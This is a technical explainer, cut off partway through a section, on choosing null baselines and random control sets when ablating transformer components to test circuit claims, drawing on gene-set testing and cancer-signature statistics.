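# Choosing null baselines for ablation evidence about model circuits

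## What an ablation shows and why it needs a comparison

In an ablation, a researcher removes part of a trained neural network and measures how much worse the network becomes at some task. Ablations are standard evidence in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out how networks compute their outputs. Researchers commonly use them to support the claim that a small group of internal parts, called a circuit, carries out a particular task. But networks usually get worse whichever parts they lose, so a drop in performance supports the claim only if it exceeds the drop from removing other, comparable parts. A null baseline is a measurement of that second drop. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, lists missing baselines among the field's problems, because many methods have never been systematically compared with simple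 alternatives such as random activations.

### The model as a graph

Most language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token (a word or a piece of one) into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer holds several attention heads, which move information from one token's position to another's, and one MLP block (short for multi-layer perceptron), which transforms the vector at each position separately. None of these parts overwrites the vector. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, described the vectors as a shared channel, the residual stream: every head and every MLP block takes its input from the stream and adds its output back in. Leaving aside some rescaling, the stream after L layers is a plain sum:

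h_L = h_0 + (a_1 + m_1) + (a_2 + m_2) + … + (a_L + m_L)

Here h_0 is the vector for the original token, a_k is the combined output of the attention heads in layer k, and m_k is the output of that layer's MLP block. The model predicts the next token from h_L.

Because the residual stream is a sum, the output of a head in layer 2 is still there in layer 9, and a component in layer 9 can use it directly. Researchers therefore treat the model as a graph whose nodes are heads and MLP blocks, with an edge from each component to every later one that can use its output. These graphs are fairly small. GPT-2 small, a 2019 model that many circuit studies use, has 144 heads and 12 MLP blocks. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) counts between 234 and 1,188 components in its five models, which have two to four billion parameters. Dividing the MLP blocks of those models into single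 neurons gives 229,376 to 350,208 nodes.

A circuit is a small subgraph of a model that researchers claim carries out a given task. The best-known example comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which studies how GPT-2 small completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the name that appears only once. The circuit has 26 attention heads. Some detect that a name has occurred twice, some steer attention away from the repeated name, and some copy the remaining name to the output.

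### Taking a component out

To ablate a component, a researcher replaces its output with another value, the replacement value, while the model runs. The simplest choice is zero. Wang and colleagues objected that zero is arbitrary, since later components may rely on a head's average output as a fixed offset, and zeroing the head removes that offset along with the information. They instead used the head's mean output over sentences with the same grammar but three unrelated names. This mean keeps whatever is constant across those sentences and removes what varies.

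Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, generally recommend replacing a component's output with its output from a run on a different input. To find where a model handles the landmark in "The Colosseum is in", a researcher runs the model on "The Louvre is in", saves the outputs, and substitutes them into the Colosseum run one component at a time. This preserves everything the two prompts share, such as the English language and the fact that a location comes next. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, instead use a constant optimised to damage performance as little as possible. The choice of replacement value changes how much an ablation harms performance, both for the group of components under test and for whatever the researcher compares it with.

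The intervention also has to remove the component it is meant to remove. In GPT-2, a final projection mixes the outputs of all the heads in a layer, so code that zeroes a head-sized slice after the projection removes part of every head's output instead of all of one head's. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, found this mistake in existing code and compared the faulty ablation with the correct one on GPT-2 small. The two sets of head scores were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.057), and the two lists of the five most important heads did not overlap.

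### Removing the set, or keeping only the set

*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (Miller et al., 2024) lists six choices that define an ablation. Five concern how to intervene: how finely to divide the model, whether to ablate nodes or edges, which replacement value to use, at which token positions, and whether to destroy a signal or restore one. The sixth is whether to ablate the circuit or everything except the circuit, which are quite different experiments.

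Ablating the candidate set, the group of components under test, tests whether the set is necessary for the task, meaning that performance falls without it. Ablating everything else tests whether the set is sufficient, meaning that it reproduces the behaviour alone. Wang and colleagues measured performance by the logit difference, the model's score for the right name minus its score for the wrong one, which averaged 3.56 in the full model. When they ablated every attention head outside their 26 and left the MLP blocks intact, 87% of that difference remained, so the circuit was close to sufficient, at least among attention heads.

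The test of necessity gave a less clear result. Wang and colleagues knocked out all the heads that normally copy the name to the output, and the logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads compensated. Heimersheim and Nanda use logic gates to explain why neither necessity nor sufficiency implies the other. If an output needs both A and B, breaking either one destroys the behaviour, but restoring only A when both are broken does nothing, so each is necessary but not sufficient. If the output needs only one of the two, restoring A brings the behaviour back, but breaking A does no harm while B still works, so each is sufficient but not necessary. Barez and colleagues remark that a circuit is rarely small, necessary and sufficient at once.

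Sufficiency and necessity experiments both need a comparison. For sufficiency, the comparison is how well other subgraphs of similar size perform when the rest of the model is removed. For necessity, it is how much removing other sets of components hurts performance. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2024) introduces tests of both kinds against random circuits. The need for a comparison is most obvious for necessity because, as Li and Subramani point out, removing any set of components reduces the network's capacity, so some loss is expected even from components with no special role in the task. Zeroing components also puts the model into a state that never occurred in training, which Huang notes can itself reduce performance.

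### One result, with and without its control

A study of grammar shows how much difference the comparison can make. In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025) looked for the parts of seven open-weight language models, with 1.5 to 7.2 billion parameters, that respond to particular rules of English syntax. A "unit" in this study is one coordinate of the residual stream at the output of one layer, not a head or an MLP block. GPT-2 XL, for instance, has 48 layers with 1,600 coordinates each, so 76,800 units. Each coordinate sums contributions from many components, so a set of units is not a circuit in the sense above, but the ablation test has the same form.

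The researchers used BLiMP, a benchmark covering 67 grammatical phenomena with 1,000 sentence pairs for each. The two sentences in a pair differ minimally, and only one is grammatical. For each phenomenon, the researchers took 500 pairs, recorded how strongly every unit responded at the last token, and used a t-test to rank the units by the difference in response between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. They ablated the top 1%, the candidate set, and measured accuracy on the other 500 pairs (the share in which the model gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability). Then they did the same with units chosen at random.

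These are the average losses of accuracy, in percentage points, across models and phenomena:

| Units ablated | Replacement value | Selected units | Random units | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | zero | 5.34 | 0.97 | 4.37 |
| 1% | zero | 7.61 | 1.68 | 5.93 |
| 5% | zero | 15.17 | 12.72 | 2.45 |
| 1% | mean | 7.88 | 5.82 | 2.06 |

The 7.88-point loss in the last row shows only that the models do worse on these sentences when the selected units are set to their mean values. The method may have found units that matter for grammar, but mean-ablating units picked at random also causes a loss of 5.82 points, about three quarters as large. From the 7.88 alone, we can't tell whether the selected units handle subject-verb agreement or whether losing them disturbs the model in general, because either would produce a loss like this. Only the remaining 2.06 points have anything to do with how the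 units were selected.

The zero-ablation result for the same 1% is much stronger, with a loss more than four times that from random units, and it is the one that Kryvosheieva and colleagues put in their main text. Ablating the selected units causes about the same loss under either replacement value, but ablating random units causes a larger loss under mean ablation. The "mean" here was an average over all units in all layers, and in five of the seven models it was so close to zero that the two methods gave nearly identical patterns of damage. The larger random-unit loss therefore probably comes mostly from the other two models, Gemma and GPT-2 XL. The 5% row shows a different problem, because its loss is the largest in the table but random units produce five sixths as much.

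Researchers can't predict how much damage a control ablation will do, so they have to measure it. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that zeroing the five attention heads most important for school-level maths problems in Llama-3.1-8B cut performance by 40.6%, while zeroing five random heads cut it by about 6%. *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures* (2026) reports that removing a targeted group of layers did less damage on average than removing the same number of layers at random. Some of the random draws included critical early layers.

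### From a comparison to a test

Is a gap of 2.06 points large? The two averages cannot settle it, because the answer depends on how much random sets differ among themselves. Suppose a tester draws 200 random sets of units, and their average loss is again 5.82 points. If 30 of the 200 cost at least 7.88 points, the selected set is nothing remarkable. If only one does, it is. (These counts are invented; the averages are compatible with either.)

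In statistical terms, each random set is a control set, and the spread of losses over the 200 random sets is the reference distribution. In the simplest case the tester would ablate every possible control set, but GPT-2 small has about 481 million sets of five heads, so in practice the tester ablates a random sample. The null hypothesis is the dull explanation that the tester tries to rule out. In this case, the null hypothesis is that ablating the candidate set does no more damage than ablating sets drawn by the same rule, though a tester might instead choose the weaker null that it does no damage at all.

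The p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the null hypothesis and the test's other assumptions hold. The ablation effect of a set S, written Δ(S), is the model's performance when intact minus its performance with S ablated. We can estimate the p-value as roughly the fraction of control sets R for which Δ(R) is at least as large as Δ(S). In the invented example, it is about 0.15 in the first case and below 0.01 in the second. Researchers usually choose a threshold beforehand, often 0.05, and reject the null hypothesis if the p-value is below it.

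*The ASA Statement on p-Values* (Wasserstein and Lazar) describes a p-value as "a statement about data in relation to a specified hypothetical explanation". It is not the probability that the explanation is true, so a p-value of 0.01 does not mean there is a 99% chance that the circuit is real. Nor does it measure the size of an effect. With enough data, a trivial gap can produce a tiny p-value, which is a reason to report the gap as well. A p-value also applies only to the explanation the tester specified. If the control sets are a poor match for the candidate circuit, a small p-value is evidence only against an explanation that was already implausible.

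### What the tester has to decide

Most of the work therefore lies in specifying the comparison. It comes down to five decisions, and the grammar study faced all of them.

1. The claim. "These units affect grammatical judgments" is a weaker claim than "these units affect them more than other units do", which is weaker again than "these units serve agreement and little else". Random units bear on the second claim. The third needs a comparison with other tasks or other phenomena.

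2. The pool, meaning the collection from which the control sets come. It could be every unit in the model or only the units outside the candidate set. If most of the pool is idle during the task, almost any active set will look important beside it.

3. What to match. Kryvosheieva and colleagues matched the number of units. A stricter control would also take the same number from each layer, or units with similarly large activations, since a candidate set might do more damage only because of where it sits or how strong its signals are.

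4. How to allow for the search. The candidate set was the top 1% of a ranking over tens of thousands of units, and the random sets went through no such selection. Testing on 500 fresh sentence pairs guards against units that looked good by luck on the first 500. It does not show what the same ranking procedure would turn up in a model with no grammatical mechanism to find.

5. How to compute significance. This includes how many control sets to draw (the zero-ablation controls used four random seeds) and what to count as an independent observation: a sentence pair, a set of units or a model. The average zero-ablation loss of 7.61 points covers seven models whose separate losses run from 0.76 in DeepSeek to 20.91 in Gemma, and Gemma and Mistral together supply more than 60% of the total. Thousands of sentence pairs can pin down the loss in each of those models very precisely and still leave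 a sample of only seven models.

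## Deciding which null hypothesis the claim has to beat

The claim comes first among these decisions because it determines which null hypothesis the tester has to reject. Geneticists faced the same problem in the 2000s. Their experiments measured the activity of thousands of genes in two groups, such as patients and healthy people, and produced long lists of genes whose activity differed between the groups. These lists were hard to interpret one gene at a time, so researchers took sets of genes with a shared function from public databases and tested each set as a whole. They had many methods for doing this, which did not all test the same hypothesis.

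### Two nulls for a set of genes

Goeman and Bühlmann (2007), in *Analyzing gene expression data in terms of gene sets*, sorted the methods by their null hypothesis. Write S for the gene set, Sᶜ for all the other genes measured, and π for the proportion of genes in a set that are truly differentially expressed. The two nulls are then:

- Self-contained null: π(S) = 0. No gene in the set is differentially expressed.
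- Competitive null: π(S) ≤ π(Sᶜ). Genes in the set are differentially expressed at most as often as the other genes.

Suppose 10 of the 50 genes in a set differ between the groups, and so do 2,000 of the 10,000 genes outside it. The self-contained null is false because ten genes in the set differ, but the competitive null is true because the proportion is 20% both inside and outside the set.

If the self-contained null holds, the competitive null must hold too, because a proportion of zero cannot exceed any other proportion. The reverse isn't true, so the self-contained null is easier to contradict, and a self-contained test almost always has more power (a higher chance of rejecting a false null). A competitive test gives up some power to support a stronger claim.

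Goeman and Bühlmann also wanted tests of gene sets to agree with tests of single genes. For a set of one gene, a self-contained test is the ordinary test of that gene, while a competitive test can give a different result, especially when many other genes are differentially expressed. A self-contained test can also be run on all the genes in the experiment as one set. This is a useful check on the data, because if no difference is detectable anywhere, there is little hope of finding one in a particular set. A competitive test can't be used this way because there would be no genes left to compare the set with.

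They also objected that competitive testing is a zero-sum game, a phrase from an earlier review. A gene set can lose its significance because genes outside it respond more strongly, even though nothing inside it has changed.

They acknowledged the main objection to self-contained tests, that such tests can be too powerful. So many genes differ between cancerous and normal tissue that no one expects the self-contained null to be true of any gene set. They still recommended self-contained tests, largely because the competitive tests of the time wrongly treated genes as independent when computing p-values.

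Later evidence favours competitive methods more than they did. Geistlinger, Csaba and colleagues (2020), in *Toward a gold standard for benchmarking gene set enrichment analysis*, ran ten methods on 57 datasets, most of them from cancers. Two self-contained methods often declared every gene set significant, and several competitive methods often declared none. On a leukaemia dataset, the same two self-contained methods declared every random set of more than 50 genes significant, as expected from the definition of a self-contained test. In the RNA sequencing datasets, at least 34% of genes were differentially expressed, and at that rate ten genes picked at random have a 98% chance of including one. Competitive methods were also better at ranking sets already linked to the disease near the top, which is a good practical reason to prefer them but doesn't fix the problems with their p-values.

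### One null with an adjustable threshold

Ebrahimpoor, Spitali and colleagues (2020), in *Simultaneous enrichment analysis of all possible gene-sets*, a paper on which Goeman is the last author, combined the two nulls into one:

π(S) ≤ c, for a threshold c between 0 and 1

Setting c to 0 gives the self-contained null, and setting it to π(W), where W is the set of all genes measured, gives the competitive null. The second setting works because π(W) is a weighted average of π(S) and π(Sᶜ), so π(S) exceeds π(W) exactly when it exceeds π(Sᶜ). The method computes a lower confidence bound on π(S) that holds for all possible sets at once, and it rejects the null for every c below that bound. Researchers can therefore choose both the sets and the threshold after seeing the data.

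In mice with a form of muscular dystrophy, the estimated share of differentially expressed genes was 23.5%. Of 209 gene sets from one database, 169 passed at c = 0 and only 11 passed at c = 0.235. One of the 11 was a set of genes involved in oxidative damage. The experiment covered 37 of its genes, and the lower bound on the share differentially expressed was 27%, or ten genes. A bound like this is more informative than a "significant" result. However, the competitive version requires an estimate of π(W), whose true value is unknown, and the protection against false positives can fail when genes inside a set are much more strongly correlated than genes outside it.

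Several popular methods also look competitive because they score a gene set against the remaining genes, but they get their p-value by shuffling the patients' labels. Shuffling removes every real difference between the groups, inside and outside the set. As Goeman and Bühlmann pointed out, the null is then that no gene anywhere is differentially expressed, which is not a competitive null. The null depends on how the researcher builds the reference distribution, even when the score compares the set with other genes.

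### What carries over to circuits

For circuits, the ablation effect Δ takes the place of the proportion π. With C for the candidate set and R for a control set drawn at random by a stated rule, the nulls become:

- Self-contained null: Δ(C) ≤ 0. Ablating the set does no damage.
- Competitive null: P(Δ(C) > Δ(R)) ≤ q. Ablating the set does more damage than ablating a control set in at most a fraction q of draws.

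The fraction q is adjustable, like c. At q = 0.5, removing the candidate only has to do more damage than removing a typical control set. Shi and colleagues, who measured damage as departure from the full model's behaviour, used q = 0.9 and 100 random circuits. A candidate passed at the 0.05 level only if removing it did more damage than removing at least 96 of the 100.

The case against self-contained tests mostly applies to circuits too. Removing almost any set of components changes the model's output a little, so a test with enough prompts and a continuous measure such as log-probability could detect an effect for nearly any set. Detecting an effect is therefore weak evidence that the set is a circuit.

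Whether an ablation shows an effect depends on the measure. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) reports an experiment on a transformer partway through training, in which ablating four first-layer heads cut accuracy on a probe task from 98% to 40%. Ablating four control heads in the same layer left probe accuracy unchanged at 98.2% but raised the model's general language-modelling loss from 3.469 to 3.511, so the control heads affect the model in a way that the probe task doesn't measure.

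Sample size also matters. In *Thought Anchors* (2025), a study of a reasoning model with 1,920 attention heads, ablating 128 heads made no significant difference to accuracy. The baseline accuracy was 64.1%, with a 95% confidence interval from 56.0% to 72.1%, so the researchers could easily have missed a loss of several points. Ablating 512 heads clearly reduced accuracy whichever heads they chose. Accuracy fell to 28% when they ablated "receiver heads", which concentrate their attention on a few earlier sentences, and to 37% when they ablated the same number of control heads. Only the nine-point difference is evidence that receiver heads in particular matter.

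A proposed circuit can also fail the self-contained test. Li and Subramani collected the MLP neurons that recurred across examples of the two-names task ("Mary and John"), and ablating them left accuracy unchanged. They repeated the experiment in Gemma 2 2B with features, which are directions in the residual stream identified by a separately trained network. Ablating the 256 features that recurred across examples left accuracy at 100%, but ablating each example's own top features lowered the log-probability of the right name by 12 to 20 nats (the natural-log unit). They concluded that the shared features encode the sentence template, while the features that select the name vary from sentence to sentence. The self-contained test is therefore worth running when performance has room to fall. On true-or-false logic problems, the same model scores 51%, which is already at chance, so ablation can't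 lower its score much.

In gene-set testing, rejecting the competitive null implies that the self-contained null is false, because a proportion cannot be negative. For circuits, rejecting the first does not guarantee that the second is false, because removing a component can improve performance, which makes its ablation effect negative. *Not All Attention Heads Are What You Need* (2025) found that removing a single head from CLIP, a model that matches images with text, could improve retrieval by up to 1.2%. Huang removed the heads of GPT-2 small one at a time and averaged the damage over random groups of five. The 5th and 95th percentiles of these averages were −0.033 and 0.113 nats, so some removals helped. If removing most control sets improves performance, a candidate with no effect will beat them, so a tester should check both nulls.

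The arguments from single genes and from the whole set don't transfer neatly either. Whether a gene set contains a differentially expressed gene depends only on its members individually, but two heads that compensate for each other can have effects near zero when ablated separately and a large effect when ablated together. Ablating the whole model should do the most damage possible, but when Shi and colleagues did this with replacement values from altered prompts, it did less damage than ablating the circuit alone for two GPT-2 small circuits. The whole-set check is still useful, but as a test of the ablation method.

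Goeman and Bühlmann's main statistical objection to competitive tests is much weaker for circuit ablations. The methods they criticised got their reference distribution by assuming that genes were independent. A circuit researcher can ablate each control set and measure its joint effect, then rank the candidate among the controls without assuming that components are independent. It is still unclear what the resulting p-value generalises to (new prompts, new component sets or new models), but the competitive null is the better default for most claims about circuits.

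### Four claims and the null for each

Papers on circuits make stronger claims than "more than comparable sets", and those claims need nulls of their own.

| Claim | Null it must beat | What the tester compares |
|---|---|---|
| The set does something for the task | Ablating it does no damage | The intact model and the ablated model, on fresh prompts |
| It does more than comparable sets | Ablating it does no more damage than ablating control sets | The candidate set and control sets drawn by a stated rule |
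| It does more for this task than other circuits do | Ablating it harms the task no more than ablating other tasks' circuits | Circuits that the same method found for other tasks |
| The method would not have found as good a circuit in a network without the mechanism | The circuit scores no better than those found where the mechanism is absent | The whole search, run on the trained network and on randomised ones |

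A circuit can beat one null hypothesis without beating another. In most cases, ablating Li and Subramani's circuits of heads and MLP blocks did more damage than ablating random sets of the same size and composition, but it harmed the circuit's own task only about as much as ablating other tasks' circuits did.

Huang found a similar pattern with five heads selected on a word-copying task. Removing them one at a time did an average of 0.412 nats of damage per head on held-out examples, compared with 0.029 for random heads and 0.051 for heads from the same layers. None of 1,000 random groups of five had an average as high (p = 0.001). Huang then subtracted the damage to arithmetic from the damage to copying and compared the difference with the same difference for random heads. This is also a test of specificity, but it varies the task, whereas the third row of the table varies the circuit. On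 this test the five heads no longer stood out clearly (p = 0.078), and in a larger rerun they stood out less (p = 0.274). The evidence supports the claim that these heads matter more than others for copying, but not that they are specific to copying.

### A large effect that fails the comparison

*Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) contains an example of a set of heads that passes the self-contained test but fails the competitive one. The study screened language models of about a billion parameters for heads that seemed to serve particular tasks, including succession, in which the model names the next item in an ordered series. In OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, ablating the selected heads cut accuracy by 80.5 percentage points, which is enough to reject the null hypothesis of no damage without a significance test.

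The study also ablated ten matched random sets, which cut accuracy by 57.5 points on average, with a standard deviation of 18.1. The selected heads therefore did 23 points more damage than the average control, or about 1.3 standard deviations. If the random effects follow a roughly bell-shaped curve, about one random set in ten would do at least as much damage. Ten sets are also too few to reach the usual 0.05 level by ranking alone. Even if the selected heads did more damage than all ten sets, the p-value could not go below 1/11, or about 0.09, because the selected set is counted among the draws. The study describes the difference as real, and it may be, but these numbers don't reject the competitive null at the 0.05 level. In an earlier comparison with a single random set, the selected heads looked twice as damaging as chance, but with ten sets the ratio is 1.4.

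OLMo's selected heads are concentrated in the first layer, and removing other heads from that layer is also very harmful. The selected heads may well be necessary for succession, but the data don't distinguish them from the other heads in that layer. The study considers a different group of OLMo heads, which attend to the previous token and are not concentrated in the first layer, a more reliable basis for a causal claim.

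Pythia, another open model, gave the opposite result on a task of choosing a larger number. The selected heads were spread over five later layers, and the matched random sets had an effect of 0.0 points with a standard deviation of 0.0. The two nulls are practically the same in this case, because any damage from the selected heads exceeds that from the controls. The study describes the ratio of selected to random damage as effectively infinite, but a loss of one point would also give an infinite ratio, so the loss itself is the figure to report.

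Controls can also do so much damage that the candidate has no room to exceed them. Li and Subramani tested circuits for a multiple-choice question about the colours of objects in OLMo-2-1B, which has only 272 heads and MLP blocks. When the circuits were drawn from the top 10% of components in each example, random sets did as much damage as the circuit. With the top 30%, the circuit reduced accuracy from 93–98% to 28–30%, and random sets reduced it to 38–63%. The question has four options, so guessing gives 25%. The circuit had therefore removed nearly all the accuracy above chance, and the gap between it and the random sets could hardly have been larger.

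## Choosing the pool and size of the random sets

Either the size of the control sets or the pool they come from can determine whether a candidate passes a competitive test.

### Why control sets must be as large as the candidate

Cancer research offers an example of why the size of the random sets matters. In many studies in the 2000s, researchers studied a biological mechanism in cells or animals, listed the genes whose activity changed with it (a "signature"), and showed that the activity of those genes in tumours predicted how long patients survived. They concluded that the mechanism was important in human cancer. Venet, Dumont and Detours (2011), in *Most Random Gene Expression Signatures Are Significantly Associated with Breast Cancer Outcome*, tried the same argument on signatures unrelated to cancer. In data on 295 breast cancer patients, survival was significantly associated with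 signatures of laughing after a meal, of where on the body skin cells come from, and of social defeat in mice.

They then compared each of 47 published breast cancer signatures with 1,000 random sets of the same number of genes. In the usual self-contained test, 42 of the signatures were significantly associated with survival. Only 18 of the 47 did better than 95% of their random sets (the abstract's figures imply 19), and 11 did worse than the median random set.

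This happens because tumours with many dividing cells are more dangerous, and cell division is linked to the activity of a great many genes. Venet and colleagues built an index of cell division from 131 genes, and 58% of the genes measured were significantly correlated with it. When they adjusted the data for this index, most of the published signatures lost most of their association with survival. Even a random set of genes therefore contains some information about survival, and a larger set usually contains more. About 26% of single genes were significant predictors, compared with more than 90% of random sets of over 100 genes. For the two largest signatures, with 714 and 1,345 genes, all 1,000 random sets were significant. A 1,345-gene signature compared with random sets of ten genes would look impressive only because of its size.

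*A Tumor initiating cell-enriched prognostic signature for HER2+:ERα− breast cancer* (2013) objected that the three unrelated signatures had fairly weak effects, that the analysis ignored whether high activity meant a better or worse outcome, and that it tested them on only one group of patients. These criticisms of the laughter example are reasonable, but they apply less to the comparison with random sets of equal size, which scored published and random signatures in the same way. Venet and colleagues also repeated that comparison with a second group of patients and a second measure of outcome, and between 29% and 40% of the published signatures beat 95% of the random ones. *Significant random signatures reveals new biomarker for breast cancer* (2019) later drew 48,000 random signatures for the original patients and obtained p-values that support Venet and colleagues' result.

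Ablation effects also grow with the size of the ablated set. In the grammar study, zeroing ten times as many random units reduced accuracy by about 13 times as much. Control sets smaller than the candidate therefore make it look more necessary than it is. They also make it look more sufficient in a sufficiency test, because a control that keeps fewer components preserves less of the model.

### Controls built from random paths

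Shi and colleagues developed a way to make such comparisons for circuits, which they treated as sets of edges connecting the model's input to its output. To build a control circuit, they started with no edges, took a random walk through the graph from the input to the output, added the edges along the way, and repeated this until the control had at least k edges. Using complete paths is important because an edge can't contribute to a task if no information from the input reaches it, or if nothing it passes on reaches the output. They then counted how many of 100 controls the circuit beat and used a binomial test to turn that count into a p-value.

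They applied their tests to six circuits. Two came from models compiled from short programs, so the true circuit was known. Researchers had discovered the other four in trained models:

- the two-names circuit in GPT-2 small
- the Greater-Than circuit, also in GPT-2 small, which completes "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a later year
- the Induction circuit in a two-layer model, which continues repeated text (having seen "Dursley", it completes "Durs" with "ley")
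- the Docstring circuit in a four-layer model, which predicts the next variable name in the documentation of a Python function

For the necessity test, Shi and colleagues drew controls of the same size as the candidate from two different pools. When they drew the controls from the complement (all the edges outside the candidate), removing any of the four discovered circuits did significantly more damage than removing the controls. When they drew the controls from the whole model, the Docstring circuit failed the test and the other three still passed.

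Controls from the complement show whether the circuit's edges matter more than the rest of the model's edges, while controls from the whole model show whether removing a random set of edges could easily do as much damage. Whole-model controls can include some of the circuit's own edges, and if those edges are essential, removing a few of them may be as harmful as removing them all. Such overlap is more likely in a small model, which may be part of the reason Docstring failed.

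To test sufficiency, Shi and colleagues compared circuits with random circuits of various sizes. The two-names and Greater-Than circuits reproduced the full model's behaviour significantly better than random circuits 90% as large as the model. The Docstring and Induction circuits outperformed random circuits 30% as large as the model.

A random circuit containing 90% of the model will often lack something essential, so a small circuit can beat it. Suppose a mechanism needs 50 particular edges and a control includes each one independently with probability 0.9. The control contains all 50 with probability 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. (Shi and colleagues added whole paths, so this is only a rough guide to their controls.) The result at 90% therefore depends on how many edges the mechanism needs as well as on how good the circuit is.

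Shi and colleagues allowed for this by also estimating how often a random circuit contained the entire candidate. If the candidate is the mechanism, random circuits should match it about as often as they contain it. The two curves roughly mirrored each other. Docstring and Induction performed similarly against random circuits but differed in how often random circuits contained them, and the researchers concluded that Induction was closer to an ideal circuit. Larger controls are therefore a useful extra test of sufficiency, but the main comparison should use controls the same size as the candidate.

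### Whether the pool should include the candidate

A toy case shows what can go wrong when the pool leaves out the candidate. A model has three components, A, B and C. Ablating A costs 10 points of accuracy, and ablating B or C costs nothing. Someone picks one of the three at random and calls it the circuit. A tester draws 99 controls, with repeats allowed, and calculates:

p = (1 + number of controls that do at least as much damage as the candidate) / (1 + 99)

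The results depend on the pool:

| Component picked | p, controls from the other two | p, controls from all three |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.01 | about 0.34 |
| B or C | 1 | 1 |

If all 99 controls come from the other two components, a random pick gets p = 0.01 one time in three. In a valid test, that would happen at most one time in a hundred. Drawing more controls makes the problem worse, since 999 draws would give p = 0.001 just as often. If the tester draws from all three components, about 33 of the 99 controls will be A itself. They tie with the candidate, so p is about 0.34, which is right because a third of random picks do this much damage.

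*Permutation tests using arbitrary permutation distributions* (2022) proves that, for tests that reshuffle data, the formula above gives a valid p-value when the real arrangement and the random ones are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them would not change their joint probability distribution. In the toy case, a random pick is exchangeable with controls drawn from all three components, because it is one more draw from the same pool, but not with controls drawn only from the other two components.

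The "balanced permutation test", a method for comparing two groups, has a similar fault. It uses only reshufflings that put half of each original group into each new group, which excludes the real grouping. *What is a randomization test?* (2022) cites numerical examples in which this test rejects true null hypotheses too often.

The same thing can happen in a real model. Suppose one of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads is far more important for a task than any other. A random set of 26 heads, the size of the two-names circuit, has an 18% chance of including it. If the tester draws controls only from the 118 heads outside the candidate set, no control can include the important head when the candidate set does, so 18% of random candidates will beat every control. If the tester draws from all 144 heads, 18% of the controls will include the important head too.

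The difference in damage between a candidate and its complement is still worth reporting, because it shows that A matters more than B and C. But 0.01 is not the probability that a random pick would do as well. For a p-value, the pool should include the candidate's own components.

Drawing the random sets from a pool that includes the candidate's heads makes the test harder to pass when the candidate is a large part of the pool. Two random sets of 26 heads out of 144 share 4.7 heads on average, so ablating a typical control does some of the same damage as ablating the candidate. Two sets of five heads share only 0.17 on average, so including the candidate's heads in the pool makes less difference.

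However, it is easy to get into the habit of excluding the candidate from the pool. *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?* (2026) tested sets of 100 attention heads in a model that processes images and text. It drew all its random controls from heads outside the discovered set, including the controls it also matched by layer.

### Heads, edges or parameters

So far "size" has meant a number of heads or edges, but two sets with the same number of components can have very different numbers of weights. In GPT-2 small, an MLP block has 24 times as many weights as an attention head, so a set of four heads and one MLP block has more than five times as many weights as a set of five heads.

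Edges are also spread unevenly over the model. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, counts 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small, with separate edges for the three kinds of input that a head takes. Later components have more possible inputs, so a head in the first layer has 3 incoming edges and a head in the last layer has 432. Randomly drawn edges will therefore lead into late layers far more often than into early ones, whereas randomly drawn heads are equally likely to come from any layer. A random set of 1,000 edges contains only 3% of the model's edges, yet Mahale notes that it touches all 156 heads and MLP blocks.

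A method can make a circuit small on one measure but not on others. *Sheaf Discovery with Joint Computation Graph Pruning and Flexible Granularity* (2024) reports the shares of weights, nodes and edges that several methods keep. In GPT-2 small, removing individual weights did not reduce the number of nodes or edges at all.

The evaluation method can also make the tested circuit larger than the one described. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of testing whether a circuit is sufficient. Edge-level evaluation keeps only the edges in the circuit. Source-level evaluation keeps every outgoing edge of any component that has at least one outgoing edge in the circuit. Source-level evaluation gave accuracies up to 85 percentage points higher, because information could flow through edges outside the circuit. It would favor random sets of edges even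 more, because they are scattered over so many components that keeping all of those components' outgoing edges could restore most of the model.

Random control sets should be the same size as the candidate circuit, measured in the units the ablation removes, and should be evaluated in exactly the same way. If the ablation removes edges, the controls should have the same number of edges as the candidate. The tester should still report how many components each set touches, since this number may differ greatly between the candidate and its controls.

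### Comparing sets within each size

Even when every control has the right size, pooling results across different sizes can reverse the comparison. Mahale's study is an example, although it measures how consistent circuits are rather than how much damage removing them does.

The study starts from the European Union's AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk AI systems to document how those systems work. Mahale asked whether two competent analysts using the same circuit-finding software would give the same account of how GPT-2 small does the two-names task. Mahale tried 15,840 combinations of seven settings, such as the replacement value and the measure of performance, and 7,561 of them produced a circuit. A fixed program turned each circuit into a short statement about which layers it mainly used (early, middle or late) and how large it was (sparse, moderate or distributed).

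The flip rate is the probability that two different combinations, chosen at random, lead to different statements. If N combinations produced a circuit and n_c of them led to statement c, the flip rate is:

F = 1 − Σ n_c(n_c − 1) / [N(N − 1)]

For example, if six of ten combinations led to "early layers" and four to "late layers", F would be 1 − (30 + 12)/90, or about 0.53. A lower flip rate means more consistent statements.

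Mahale compared the discovered circuits with random sets of edges of the same sizes. When the study pooled all sizes, the flip rate was 0.7316 for discovered circuits and 0.6774 for random ones, so the discovered circuits seemed less consistent than chance. When it compared only circuits of equal size, the flip rates were 0.2746 and 0.4230, and the order was reversed. These are the flip rates at some of the sizes:

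| Edges | Discovered circuits | Flip rate, discovered | Flip rate, random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2,492 | 0.45 | 0.73 |
| 50 | 519 | 0.46 | 0.73 |
| 200 | 199 | 0.51 | 0.64 |
| 500 | 236 | 0.43 | 0.14 |
| 1,000 | 380 | 0.51 | 0.00 |
| 2,000 | 312 | 0.57 | 0.00 |
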